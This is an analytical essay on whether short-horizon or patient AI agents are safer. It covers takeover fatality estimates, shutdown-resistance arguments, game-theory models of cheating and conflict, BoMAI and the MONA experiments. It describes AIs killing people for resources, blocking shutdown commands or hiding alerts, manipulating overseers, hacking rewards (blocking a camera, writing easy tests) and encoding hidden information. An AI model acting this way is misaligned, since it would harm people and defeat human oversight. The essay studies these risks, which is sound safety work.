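Yudkowsky calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because Earth covers that fraction of the sky as seen from the Sun. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault can easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to hand it over.

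Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to be able to pay for their sunlight. They might not be able to make more out of Earth's sunlight than the AI could, even though economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade when one of them is better at producing everything. Horses could still work after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take energy from both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more energy than collecting it used. Enclosing the Sun would freeze the biosphere even if the AI took no energy from it directly.

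Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Soares's post that the size of the gain matters more than Soares allowed. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on preserving the environment and on honouring gods they don't believe in. When an AI has so little to gain, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would determine whether it killed everyone. He thought it hard to be confident that an AI would have no such preference about the civilization that created it.

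Ryan Greenblatt made a more detailed estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI. An AI expanding its industry as fast as possible might boil the oceans, and keeping people alive through this would probably slow it down by less than a month. With a delay that short, it would lose well under a billionth of its long-run resources. An AI that cared slightly about people might only move them into shelters, since saving the rest of the biosphere would mean giving up more resources.

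Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would have at least this slight concern at perhaps 85%, and the chance that something would stop that concern from being enough at about 20%. If misaligned AIs take over, he expected about half of all people to die, including deaths during the takeover itself, and gave extinction a 25% chance. He called these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the percentages are best read as his opinion.

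Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it all of our values at a low weight. The AI has to care about people in precisely the right way, which is a narrow target. The Bit Universe agent that fills a region with 1s is an example of missing this target.

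Yudkowsky and Christiano seem to disagree mainly about how likely training is to leave an AI with a weak preference that actually keeps people alive. Yudkowsky accepts that people could live on a small part of the sunlight reaching Earth, and Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for resources. A weak preference that people exist might be enough for Christiano's argument, but a weak preference for things that resemble people might not be.

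### Sparing people costs more for an AI in a hurry

The figure of a billionth applies to an AI that cares about the very distant future almost as much as about today. Greenblatt makes an exception for "impatient" AIs, for which a month's delay would mean losing much more than a millionth. Christiano also lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people.

The exception for impatient AIs also covers AIs that are patient by human standards. If nearly all the value lies after the expansion, an AI that discounts the future by 1% a year loses about 0.08% of that value from a month's delay, which is over 800,000 times more than a billionth. An AI that discounts by half each year loses 5.6%. For the loss to be only a billionth, the discount rate would have to be roughly a millionth of 1% a year.

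Greenblatt adds that impatience usually makes a takeover less likely, because the AI cares less about what it would win and is more likely to accept a deal. The scenario doesn't apply to an AI that looks only a day or a month ahead, because the expansion would take years.

Such an AI might still want the resources around it, and people use a much larger share of those than of the resources an AI could reach over a long future. Two agents, again with invented numbers, illustrate the difference. The first is confined for ten hours to a data centre with 1,000 processors, 900 of which people are using. To spare those people, it would have to give up 9,000 of the 10,000 processor-hours within its reach, or 90%. The second expects to have 10¹⁵ processor-hours over its future, and would have to give up a million of them, or a billionth, to spare people.

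Whether the confined agent is more dangerous depends on what "caring a little" means. If each agent would give up 1% of what it could have to avoid harming people, the patient agent spares them and the confined one doesn't. The reverse is true if each would give up a fixed 100,000 processor-hours, as with the fixed aversion to theft discussed earlier. Christiano and Greenblatt both argue in terms of shares, which makes the patient agent look safer. Nobody knows whether a share or a fixed amount is closer to how a trained system would weigh harm to people.

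Rivals can also make a patient AI hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares point out elsewhere on their website that people might soon build a second superintelligence that would compete with the first. This gives the first a deadline it doesn't control and might push it to act before it is ready. They also expect an AI to prefer fast plans because less can go wrong in a week than in a century. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover. If every AI expands two days sooner, they gain almost nothing in total, but if only one does, it may get a much larger share.

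### Removing people who might interfere

An AI might harm people who have nothing it wants, because they could get in its way. Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replied that a powerful AI would have the resources to assign several AI guards to every person. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin objects to Greenblatt that people would fight back if industrial expansion were killing them, so Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

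The most general version of the argument comes from Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*. People can switch an AI off or change its goal at any time. If they might do so before the AI achieves its goal, its expected success is

X* − vL

where X* is what it would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, v is the probability of an intervention and L is the average loss if one happens. Reducing v helps with almost any goal. Unlike the theorems about POWER, this doesn't require an average over random goals. Clark acknowledges Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires don't favour survival, but replies that a goal which takes time to achieve supplies its own reason to keep running.

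Clark lists four things an AI could do about the risk of intervention: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. The argument doesn't establish which is best. A goal that requires human welfare rules out killing everyone, but it may not rule out manipulating the people who can shut the AI down. If 1,000 people oversee an AI that adds up the welfare of eight billion, harming those overseers affects only one person in eight million. The AI has much less reason to harm them if living under an AI that nobody can correct is itself a loss for all eight billion, or if it treats people's autonomy as something it must never violate.

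Clark requires only that the goal take some time to achieve and that the AI keep running and keep its goal during that time. This is enough to make vL positive if every intervention is a pure loss, but not enough to make resistance worthwhile. Suppose people have a one-in-a-thousand chance of shutting the AI down each hour, and a shutdown would destroy all of the task's value to the AI. The risk of shutdown is then about 0.02% for a ten-minute task, 2.4% for a one-day task and 99.98% for a one-year task. If a foolproof way of preventing shutdown reduced the task's value by 1%, it would be worth using for the one-day and one-year tasks but not for the ten-minute one.

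These figures assume that the AI cares about the whole task. If it works on a year-long project but cares only about the next ten minutes, its motive is no stronger than for a ten-minute task. In the hub example, too, a more patient agent would give up more to avoid shutdown, and Clark cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that suggest the same.

The argument doesn't apply to some goals that take time. If an AI can start a process that finishes without it, being switched off afterwards doesn't set back the goal. Clark also excludes any AI that expects to benefit from correction. If overseers wrongly stop an AI in 2% of its runs but save it from an equally harmful mistake in 5%, the AI does better with them than without them, even if it is completely certain of its goal.

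A short horizon also affects what an AI would do to prevent an intervention. Removing people from power or killing them would usually take far longer than ten minutes, while hiding an alert or cutting off an operator's access might take a second. The risk of shutdown also varies over time. When an operator starts typing the command to stop a task, an agent that cares only about the next ten minutes is about to lose nearly everything it cares about, and blocking the command would benefit it immediately.

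## How a short horizon affects restraint, retaliation and cooperation

An agent that steals compute may later lose its account, but this risk deters it only if it cares about the future. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that short-sighted AIs are safer.

An agent with a short horizon can still show some restraint, for example because it is averse to theft itself. But agents with different goals often treat each other well mainly because they expect to meet again. A restaurant next to a tourist attraction can get away with serving bad food because few of its customers would have come back anyway, while a restaurant that depends on local regulars would lose them.

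### Cooperation between agents that meet repeatedly

Suppose an AI agent and a research group share a power supply, and each has agreed to use half. In every round, each side either keeps to its half or takes more. If both keep to the agreement, each gets R = 3. If both take more, the supply keeps failing and each gets P = 1. If only one takes more, it gets T = 5 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, each side does better by taking more, whatever the other side does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side also takes more. Both sides therefore take more and end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

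Repetition can change the outcome. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats, and then never cooperates again. Let δ be a player's discount factor, which works exactly like γ. Cooperating forever is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

and cheating now is worth T once and P in every later round:

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that cooperation is at least as good if R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

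δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these numbers the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who cheats gains 2 units now and loses 2 in every later round, and at δ = 0.5 all the later rounds together count as much as the present one.

An effective horizon of two rounds is not a demanding requirement, but it assumes that the other side notices immediately. If the cheat collects T for m rounds before the punishment starts, the condition becomes

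δ^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold for the discount factor δ rises to 0.933 if detection takes ten rounds and to 0.993 if it takes a hundred. If a round is one day and an agent's discount factor is 0.99 per day, punishment has to start within 68 days to deter it. Reading the electricity meter monthly would therefore be enough, while a quarterly reading could come too late.

Cooperation also requires that the two sides not know which round will be the last. If both know that round 20 is the last, nothing deters either of them from cheating in it, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in round 20 regardless, neither has anything to lose by cheating in round 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An AI that gives no weight to anything after a known deadline is in this position.

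Cooperation can survive if the AI doesn't know which round will be the last. A 90% chance of another round has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9, on top of any discounting the AI already does. People can therefore reduce an AI's stake in a relationship without changing its goal. If there were a 60% chance that its owner would replace it after each round, and the AI cared only about what it could get while running, even a perfectly patient AI would do better to cheat.

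Each player must meet the condition, so a patient research group can't make up for a short-sighted AI. Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even two very patient players will cheat if each expects the other to, because neither gains by being the only one to stop.

### Using up what would otherwise regrow

A short-sighted agent can also do lasting damage with nobody there to cheat. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, studied when it could be profitable to wipe out a population of animals. (He is not the Clark who wrote *The Veto Variable*.)

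Suppose catching a fish brings its owner a profit of 1. If the owner leaves it in the sea, there will be 1 + g fish next year, where g is the population's growth rate, and these are worth δ(1 + g) today. Catching the fish now is better if δ(1 + g) is less than 1. In terms of the discount rate r, defined by δ = 1/(1 + r), this condition is r > g. An owner who can earn 8% a year by investing elsewhere has no financial reason to keep fish whose population grows by 5% a year.

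This doesn't yet mean extinction, because populations usually grow faster in percentage terms when they are less crowded. As the owner thins out the fish, the growth rate rises, and the owner stops where the growth from leaving one more fish equals r. The simplest model of this kind assumes logistic growth and ignores the cost of fishing. In that model, if the population can grow by at most 10% a year, a perfectly patient owner keeps half of the largest population the sea can support. An owner with a discount rate of 5% keeps a quarter, and one with a rate above 10% keeps none.

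Extinction is therefore the most profitable policy when the discount rate is above the population's highest growth rate and the owner can still make money on the last few animals. Rare fish are often expensive to find, so the owner may stop before the population is gone. If each fish left in the sea makes the others cheaper to catch, the discount rate also has to exceed the growth rate by a wider margin.

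The result also depends on how the owner values a large catch. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser let the benefit vary non-linearly with the catch, for instance with each extra fish adding less than the one before. Even with a discount rate above the growth rate, extinction was then the best policy only if the population started small. An AI that gained little from each extra unit of energy might likewise leave a large stock partly intact, but this would not protect a small stock.

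Economists often recommend private ownership as a cure for overfishing, since an owner who leaves a fish in the sea can catch its offspring later. *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, which discusses Clark's later work, explains that this can fail if the owner's discount rate is high enough. It also notes that a fishery open to everyone produces the same outcome as a single owner with an infinite discount rate, because a patient fisher gains nothing by leaving fish for others to catch. Several AI agents drawing on one unprotected resource might therefore use it up even if each of them cares about the distant future.

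The thresholds for an AI could be very high. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an agent would conserve only resources that grow by more than about 1% a day. Algae can grow that fast, but forests and whale populations can't. An agent with a fixed end date would instead let the stock grow for as long as possible and then take everything just before the deadline.

Energy and compute mostly don't regrow the way fish do. An hour on a chip is gone whether or not anybody uses it, so using it today leaves no less for tomorrow. Diesel in a tank doesn't grow, so any agent that discounts the future would rather burn it now unless it expects to need it more later. A reservoir refills with rain however little water is left, so draining it may leave people short of water for one season but not for all the later ones.

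The equipment is probably the closest parallel to a fishery. If an agent in charge of a data centre skips maintenance, it gets more computing this month but has fewer working machines next year. An agent that plans only a month ahead would have reason to skip maintenance even if nobody else used the data centre.

### When patience favours fighting

So far, caring about the future has made agents behave better, but it can also lead them to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, show that two sides can choose war without the misjudgement, missing information or irrationality that people usually use to explain it. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so sharing is better in the short run. But if a side that does well today is also in a stronger position tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound, and a peaceful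 settlement means giving up the chance of a permanent advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the planning horizon. In each round, two armed sides split a resource of size 1 equally, and each loses c = 0.05 by staying armed. Peace is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 per round to each side.

They could instead fight once. The fight destroys d = 0.4 of that round's pie, and each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 0.6. With no rival left, the winner takes the whole pie in every later round and doesn't need to stay armed. In the round of the fight, each side expects 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. In every later round it expects 0.5, an even chance of getting the whole pie.

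Fighting therefore costs each side 0.2 now, which is d/2, and gains it 0.05 in every later round, which is c. It pays if

cδ/(1 − δ) > d/2, or δ/(1 − δ) > d/(2c).

Here d/(2c) is 4, so fighting is worth more than peace if δ is above 0.8. At δ = 0.5, peace is worth 0.9 in total and fighting 0.75. At δ = 0.9, peace is worth 4.5 and fighting 4.75. The patient side fights because it would rather accept one destructive round than spend resources on weapons forever.

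The example doesn't assume that either side is greedy or hostile, and before the fight each expects the same average share of the pie as under peace. The only lasting gain from fighting is the saving on weapons. If staying armed took no resources, neither side could expect to gain from fighting, whatever the discount factor.

A stronger side needs less patience for fighting to be worthwhile. Suppose one side has a 60% chance of winning but gets only half the resources in peacetime. Fighting is then its better option if δ is above about 0.48. Its rival might offer it a larger share to prevent the fight, but only if the rival trusted it to keep to the deal.

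How long victory lasts matters even more. If the loser recovered after ten rounds and both sides returned to sharing, the threshold would rise only slightly, from 0.8 to about 0.82. If it recovered after four rounds or fewer, fighting wouldn't be worthwhile for any agent that discounts the future at all, because four rounds of saving 0.05 only just make up for the 0.2 lost in the fight. An AI that took over one server would probably keep its advantage only briefly, since the owner could wipe the machine and start again. The advantage might last longer if the AI had copied itself to places nobody could reach.

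This helps explain why patience had opposite effects in two experiments described earlier. Removing a rival in the apple-gathering game brought a lasting advantage, while a player who chose selfishly in the donation game could lose future help.

### The same agent in different situations

Suppose a round lasts one year in all of these examples, and that the fish population can grow by at most 5% a year. The discount factors at which an agent causes trouble are then as follows:

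| Situation | What the agent does | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a power supply, with cheating noticed after one round | Cheats | Below 0.5 |
| Owning a stock that grows by at most 5% a round | Uses it up | Below 0.952 |
| Facing an equal rival, with a lasting victory available | Fights | Above 0.8 |

Whatever its discount factor, an agent breaks its agreement, uses up the stock or fights. At 0.4 it breaks its agreement and uses up the stock. At 0.6 it only uses up the stock, at 0.9 it uses up the stock and fights, and at 0.97 it only fights.

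With these numbers, changing the situation does more good than changing the agent's horizon. If the loser of a fight could recover within four rounds, no agent would fight, and every agent with a discount factor above 0.952 would behave well throughout. If instead the stock could grow by 30% a year, agents with discount factors between about 0.77 and 0.8 would behave well.

Whether a longer horizon makes an agent safer therefore depends on whether victory lasts, whether punishment arrives in time and whether the resource regrows. Regrowth matters only if it depends on how much of the resource the agent leaves behind. Collecting sunlight today does not reduce the amount available tomorrow, so a longer horizon gives an agent no reason to collect less.

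### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, proposes using the long-run value of trade to prevent conflict between people and AI. Capable AI systems would have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. The purpose is human safety, so the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs have feelings.

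They expect conflict if the law stays as it is. An AI system is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that it has the wrong goals can shut it down or retrain it. An AI that expects this has little to lose by attacking first, and for the same reason further penalties would hardly deter it. Their model is another prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

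In their view, a right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve the problem, because people would lose whatever the AI gained from it. People would be tempted to take the right back later, and the AI would know this. The arrangement is also fragile. In their model, it works when a lone attacker gets 5,000, but at 3,999 no concession of any size satisfies both sides.

Trade can leave both sides better off; for example, people might offer an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. Without enforceable contracts, each trade has the same payoffs as the shared power supply: 5 for cheating an honest partner, 3 each for an honest trade and 1 each for no trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, the 5 falls to 2 and honest trade becomes the better choice. After 1,667 honest trades at 3 each, an AI has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

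Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say in a footnote that including it would generally just require more trades. With their numbers, this is true only for an extremely patient AI. If the discount factor is δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.999, no number of trades is worth more than 3,000.

They stress that their numbers are schematic, so 0.9994 isn't an estimate of anything, but it does show how frequent trades would have to be. Completing 1,667 trades takes more than four and a half years at one a day, but only about 28 hours at one a minute. If an AI's horizon is measured in clock time, frequent deals give it a much larger stake in peace than rare deals that are each worth no more.

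This comparison still overstates what the short-sighted AI would gain from conflict, because it treats the 5,000 as something the AI could enjoy at once. In the model, that figure represents control of everything that survives the conflict. Most of the benefit would come later, since the AI can't use most of the world's resources in a day, and an AI that cares only about today would place no value on that later benefit.

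It helps to separate what an attack brings immediately from what it brings later. Suppose trade is worth 3 per round, and an attack is worth L in the first round and a in every round after that. Attacking is better if

L − 3 > (3 − a)·δ/(1 − δ).

Suppose an AI earns 3 units per round while at peace with humans, and δ is the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. If attacking would gain it 13 units at once but only 2 per round afterwards, it attacks when δ is below about 0.91, so a short-sighted AI is more dangerous than a patient one. If attacking would instead lose it 7 units in the first round but earn it 4 per round afterwards, it attacks when δ is above about 0.91, so the patient AI is more dangerous.

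The proposal therefore works only if an AI earns more per round with people than it would without them. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AIs become better than people at everything, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who is also excellent at tax returns may still hire an accountant, because an hour of legal work earns her more than the accountant charges. Likewise, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers if maintaining them itself would take computing time it could use to find primes.

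This argument has different consequences for compute and for energy. People don't need advanced chips to live. If chips are what limits the AI, it can trade energy to people and still benefit. If energy is what limits it, keeping people alive uses up energy it is short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that their model fails in that case, and that the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

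Some writers suggest that a powerful AI might escape an energy shortage by inventing working fusion reactors. But reactors take years to build, so an AI with a planning horizon of a month would have little use for one, or for a conquest that took longer than a month. It would be more likely to divert power from its neighbours than to try to take over the grid.

A short horizon also removes much of the motive for the war that the proposal is meant to prevent. If an AI cares only about the next hour, a shutdown planned for next month gives it no reason to attack today. Salib and Goldstein warn of a "Thucydides Trap", in which the stronger side attacks before a growing rival can overtake it. People who expected AI to become dangerous in ten years might have this motive, but a short-sighted AI wouldn't worry about its rival's growth. Fear of an attack in the next few minutes would still affect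 it.

### What horizon the proposal needs

Horizons also affect whether peace lasts once trade has begun. Salib and Goldstein say in another footnote that peace requires a game without a known last round. With their main numbers, a patient AI that knew when trade would end would gain more by attacking than by continuing to trade once fewer than 1,667 trades were left. People who foresaw this would have reason to attack earlier.

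Their appendix seems to avoid the problem. Its game has only three rounds, and both sides trade in all of them. Each trade is worth 4, so trading in every round earns 12. A side that attacks a peaceful partner ends with a total of 10 no matter which round it attacks in, so it gives up whatever it earned before. If it kept the 8 from the first two trades, attacking in the last round would leave it with 18, more than the 12 from trading in every round.

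The assumption could be realistic if an AI kept its earnings in bank accounts that a war would destroy. But the threat of losing those savings would not deter a short-sighted AI much, because it places no value on money it doesn't expect to spend within its horizon.

Salib and Goldstein also point to evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is the stronger evidence, because peaceful cities may have attracted more trade. But people generally care about what happens years from now, so neither result shows how an agent with a one-day horizon would respond to a chance to trade.

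Even without any danger of war, a short-sighted AI may be a poor partner in ordinary trade. In the contract game, a court takes 3 units from a cheat. Honest trade is the better choice only if that future loss is worth at least 2 units to the AI when it decides whether to cheat. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the AI has to expect judgment within 40 days. If the case took a year, damages would have to be about 78 units to deter cheating, which is 26 times what the AI earns from an honest trade, and it might not own that much.

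People could instead take a deposit that the AI loses immediately if it cheats, or hand over computing time in small instalments and stop the first time the AI fails to deliver its side. Either way, the penalty falls within the horizon of an AI that plans only days or even minutes ahead. But these methods cover fewer kinds of deal. Salib and Goldstein make this point about trades in which both sides deliver at once, and it would also be hard to trade computing time minute by minute for a vaccine that takes a year to develop.

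## Training AI systems to plan only a short way ahead

Designers who want to use a short horizon as a safety measure have to get an AI to disregard what happens after the horizon and limit what it can gain before then. One proposal is to confine the agent to a room until its horizon has passed. Another is to let it act in the world but train it on an overseer's opinion of each step.

### A short horizon in a sealed room

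*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) and presents it as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis. BoMAI is designed so that it would not compete with people for energy, unlike the advanced agents that Cohen and Hutter later argued would compete for all that is available.

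BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with no connection to the outside world. A human operator sits in the room, reads the agent's text on a screen, types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. To leave, the operator presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. The agent gets no reward for the remaining steps. It chooses actions only to maximize reward within the current episode.

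Suppose the agent could persuade the operator to buy it ten thousand chips. The operator can't order them without opening the door, and by then the agent has received all the reward it cares about. The chips would only help in later episodes, which the agent ignores when choosing what to do. The same is true of a power station or control over a government.

A short horizon wouldn't be enough without the locked room. If an hour-long episode gave the agent internet access, it might spend ten minutes breaking into the system that records its rewards, then collect the maximum reward for the remaining fifty. It might also take over other people's processors if they helped it finish the task in time. The locked door prevents the agent from benefiting this way from anything outside the room, because the benefit can't arrive before the episode ends, however fast the agent works.

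The room wouldn't be enough without the short horizon either. An agent that maximized reward over all its future episodes could persuade the operator to leave and arrange something that would raise its rewards next week, so the door would only delay it.

Even with both, the agent can benefit from power inside the room, including power over the operator. It could flatter, deceive or threaten the operator to get higher rewards. It also has a reason to stop the operator from leaving early, since it would then lose the rest of the episode's reward. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI might give a convincing answer instead of a correct one, but they don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover the fault and ask again. In a later episode, for example, they could ask for the best argument against the earlier answer. This works well for a faulty proof, but it is less reassuring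 for a design that people build before they find the fault.

BoMAI learns a model of the world from experience, and its experience fits two models equally well, one in which its reward is the number the operator enters and another in which its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting a process that tampers with the memory after the door opens. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's camera example faced the same ambiguity.

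Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward has to keep track of the outside world while the episode runs, whereas a correct model can wait until the episode is over. Before seeing any evidence, the agent gives a model that uses ℓ memory cells a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. With a small enough β, the agent will almost certainly end up using only harmless models.

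The proof assumes that any accurate model of the harmful kind needs more memory than the true model. Cohen and colleagues support this assumption with their finding that the better agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption more plausible, but the game environments are much simpler than an operator, a room and everything outside it.

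The guarantee also applies only eventually. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) restates the result and gives only informal reasons to expect good behaviour before then. In the meantime, a human mentor takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them. This happens less and less often, and the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. Its practical contribution is the combination of a short horizon and a sealed room, which suits an adviser that answers questions but not an agent that has to send emails, run software or rent servers.

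### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a method for agents that act over many steps. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that work together but wouldn't be enough separately. An example would be seizing a server now to score better later.

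Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards, so a later reward can reinforce an action that prepared the way for it. MONA trains the agent to maximize only

r₀ + A

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's approval. The overseer estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing its results. The training algorithm then reinforces the action according to the sum, and nothing that happens later changes this.

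Suppose an agent has a long data analysis to do. Cleaning the data earns no immediate reward, but the overseer can see why it will help and approves. Copying itself onto another team's server would also help, by doubling the agent's speed from the tenth step onward. Ordinary training would reinforce the copying because of the extra reward it brings later. MONA leaves out that later reward, so it would reinforce the copying only if the overseer approved of it.

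Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim with causal diagrams. An agent has a "control incentive" over something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, what the agent is maximizing. Ordinary training gives the agent a control incentive over every later state and reward, while MONA limits this to the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's opinion of the present step.

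### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct tests that were very easy to pass, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The agent trained with MONA had lower measured rewards but did better on a separate set of good tests.

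In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA agent didn't also write easy tests, since they were just as correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He said the team hadn't tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. An agent given ordinary training with the same scorer still learned the hack, so short-sighted training did make a difference. But it only removed the reward for preparing a hack. Something else still had to lead the agent to write good tests, either the overseer or the agent's existing habits.

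The second setting was a loan application. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it from that version alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning hardly ever mentioned nationality, yet scored higher than was possible without using it. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten application, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its performance.

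The third, Camera Dropbox, is closest to the payback calculation. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera takes extra steps at the start but brings an extra reward later, and even twenty extra steps would reduce the total reward by only 0.2. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the released results for a neural network agent. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA, it never did so, and it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

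Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the training looked in Camera Dropbox and found that longer horizons made the hack more likely. When they added random errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, though, some horizons were long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

A planning horizon of several steps moves forward as the agent acts, so it could bring back the endless doubling of the earlier toy model. With a one-step horizon, that agent would work instead of doubling, because doubling earns nothing in that step. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the effects of a multi-step horizon are hard to predict, and give an example where an agent that looks two steps ahead does much worse overall than one that looks one step ahead.

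### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 match by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move turned out to be brilliant, but it looked like a mistake to experts, so an overseer would probably have scored it badly.

How much performance an agent loses under MONA depends on how the overseer scores its actions. If the overseer's approval of an action equals the total later reward that a perfect long-term planner would expect after it, MONA produces a perfect long-term plan. If the approval equals the later reward that a human expert would expect to earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert. So in principle, a one-step horizon need not make an agent worse at long tasks.

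MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take one step. In the programming setting, the agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step too small, by a safe margin, to do unacceptable harm. This could be difficult for an agent with powerful tools. If one command can rent a thousand servers or delete another team's work, the overseer has to judge that command correctly, because the short horizon won't stop the agent from issuing it.

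Training a system to plan only a short way ahead also does not guarantee a short-sighted agent. Language models learn by predicting one piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A system may also acquire goals during training that extend beyond the training episode.

### When the overseer approves of gathering resources

Farquhar and colleagues don't test an overseer who rewards an agent for acquiring energy or compute, but their results suggest what would happen. Suppose an agent chooses between three actions:

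| Action | Immediate reward | Approval for extra compute alone | Approval that counts the other team's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the task | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent more processors | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop another team's job and use its processors | 0 | 4 | −5 |

With no approval, the agent carries on. If the overseer considers only how much compute the task will have, the agent takes the other team's processors. If the overseer also counts that team's loss, the agent rents processors instead. The agent looks one step ahead in all three cases.

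If the overseer's approval reflects everything a patient agent would gain from a resource, the present reward includes the value of the future, as in the construction described earlier. A MONA agent will then acquire whatever the patient agent would. The short horizon prevents only acquisitions that the overseer doesn't see the value of or doesn't approve of. It wouldn't protect outsiders if the company overseeing the agent wanted their share of the chips, because the agent would be doing what its overseer intended.

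If the overseer sees no difference between rented and stolen processors, the agent's choice depends on small differences in the scores or on its habits, as in the tests that Filan asked about. An overseer might encourage theft without wanting it, just by scoring the agent on the number of processors it controls.

An overseer's approval can also restrain a short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent gains 5 units now by skipping maintenance in a data centre, but loses 20 next year. On its own, the agent skips the maintenance. If the overseer lowers its approval of skipping by 20 to account for next year's loss, the agent does the maintenance, even though it places no value on next year. The overseer can also lower its approval for actions that lead to a later punishment or a drained reservoir. This answers much of the objection that short-sighted agents have no reason to hold back, as long as the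 overseer notices the loss and cares about it.

However, overseers can misjudge the future. Filan raised an older objection with Lindner, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer expects the book to sell well, without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. Short-sighted training then rewards the first step of a bad long-term plan. Similarly, an overseer might approve a chip purchase because the chips would help with the task, without seeing what else the agent could do with them.

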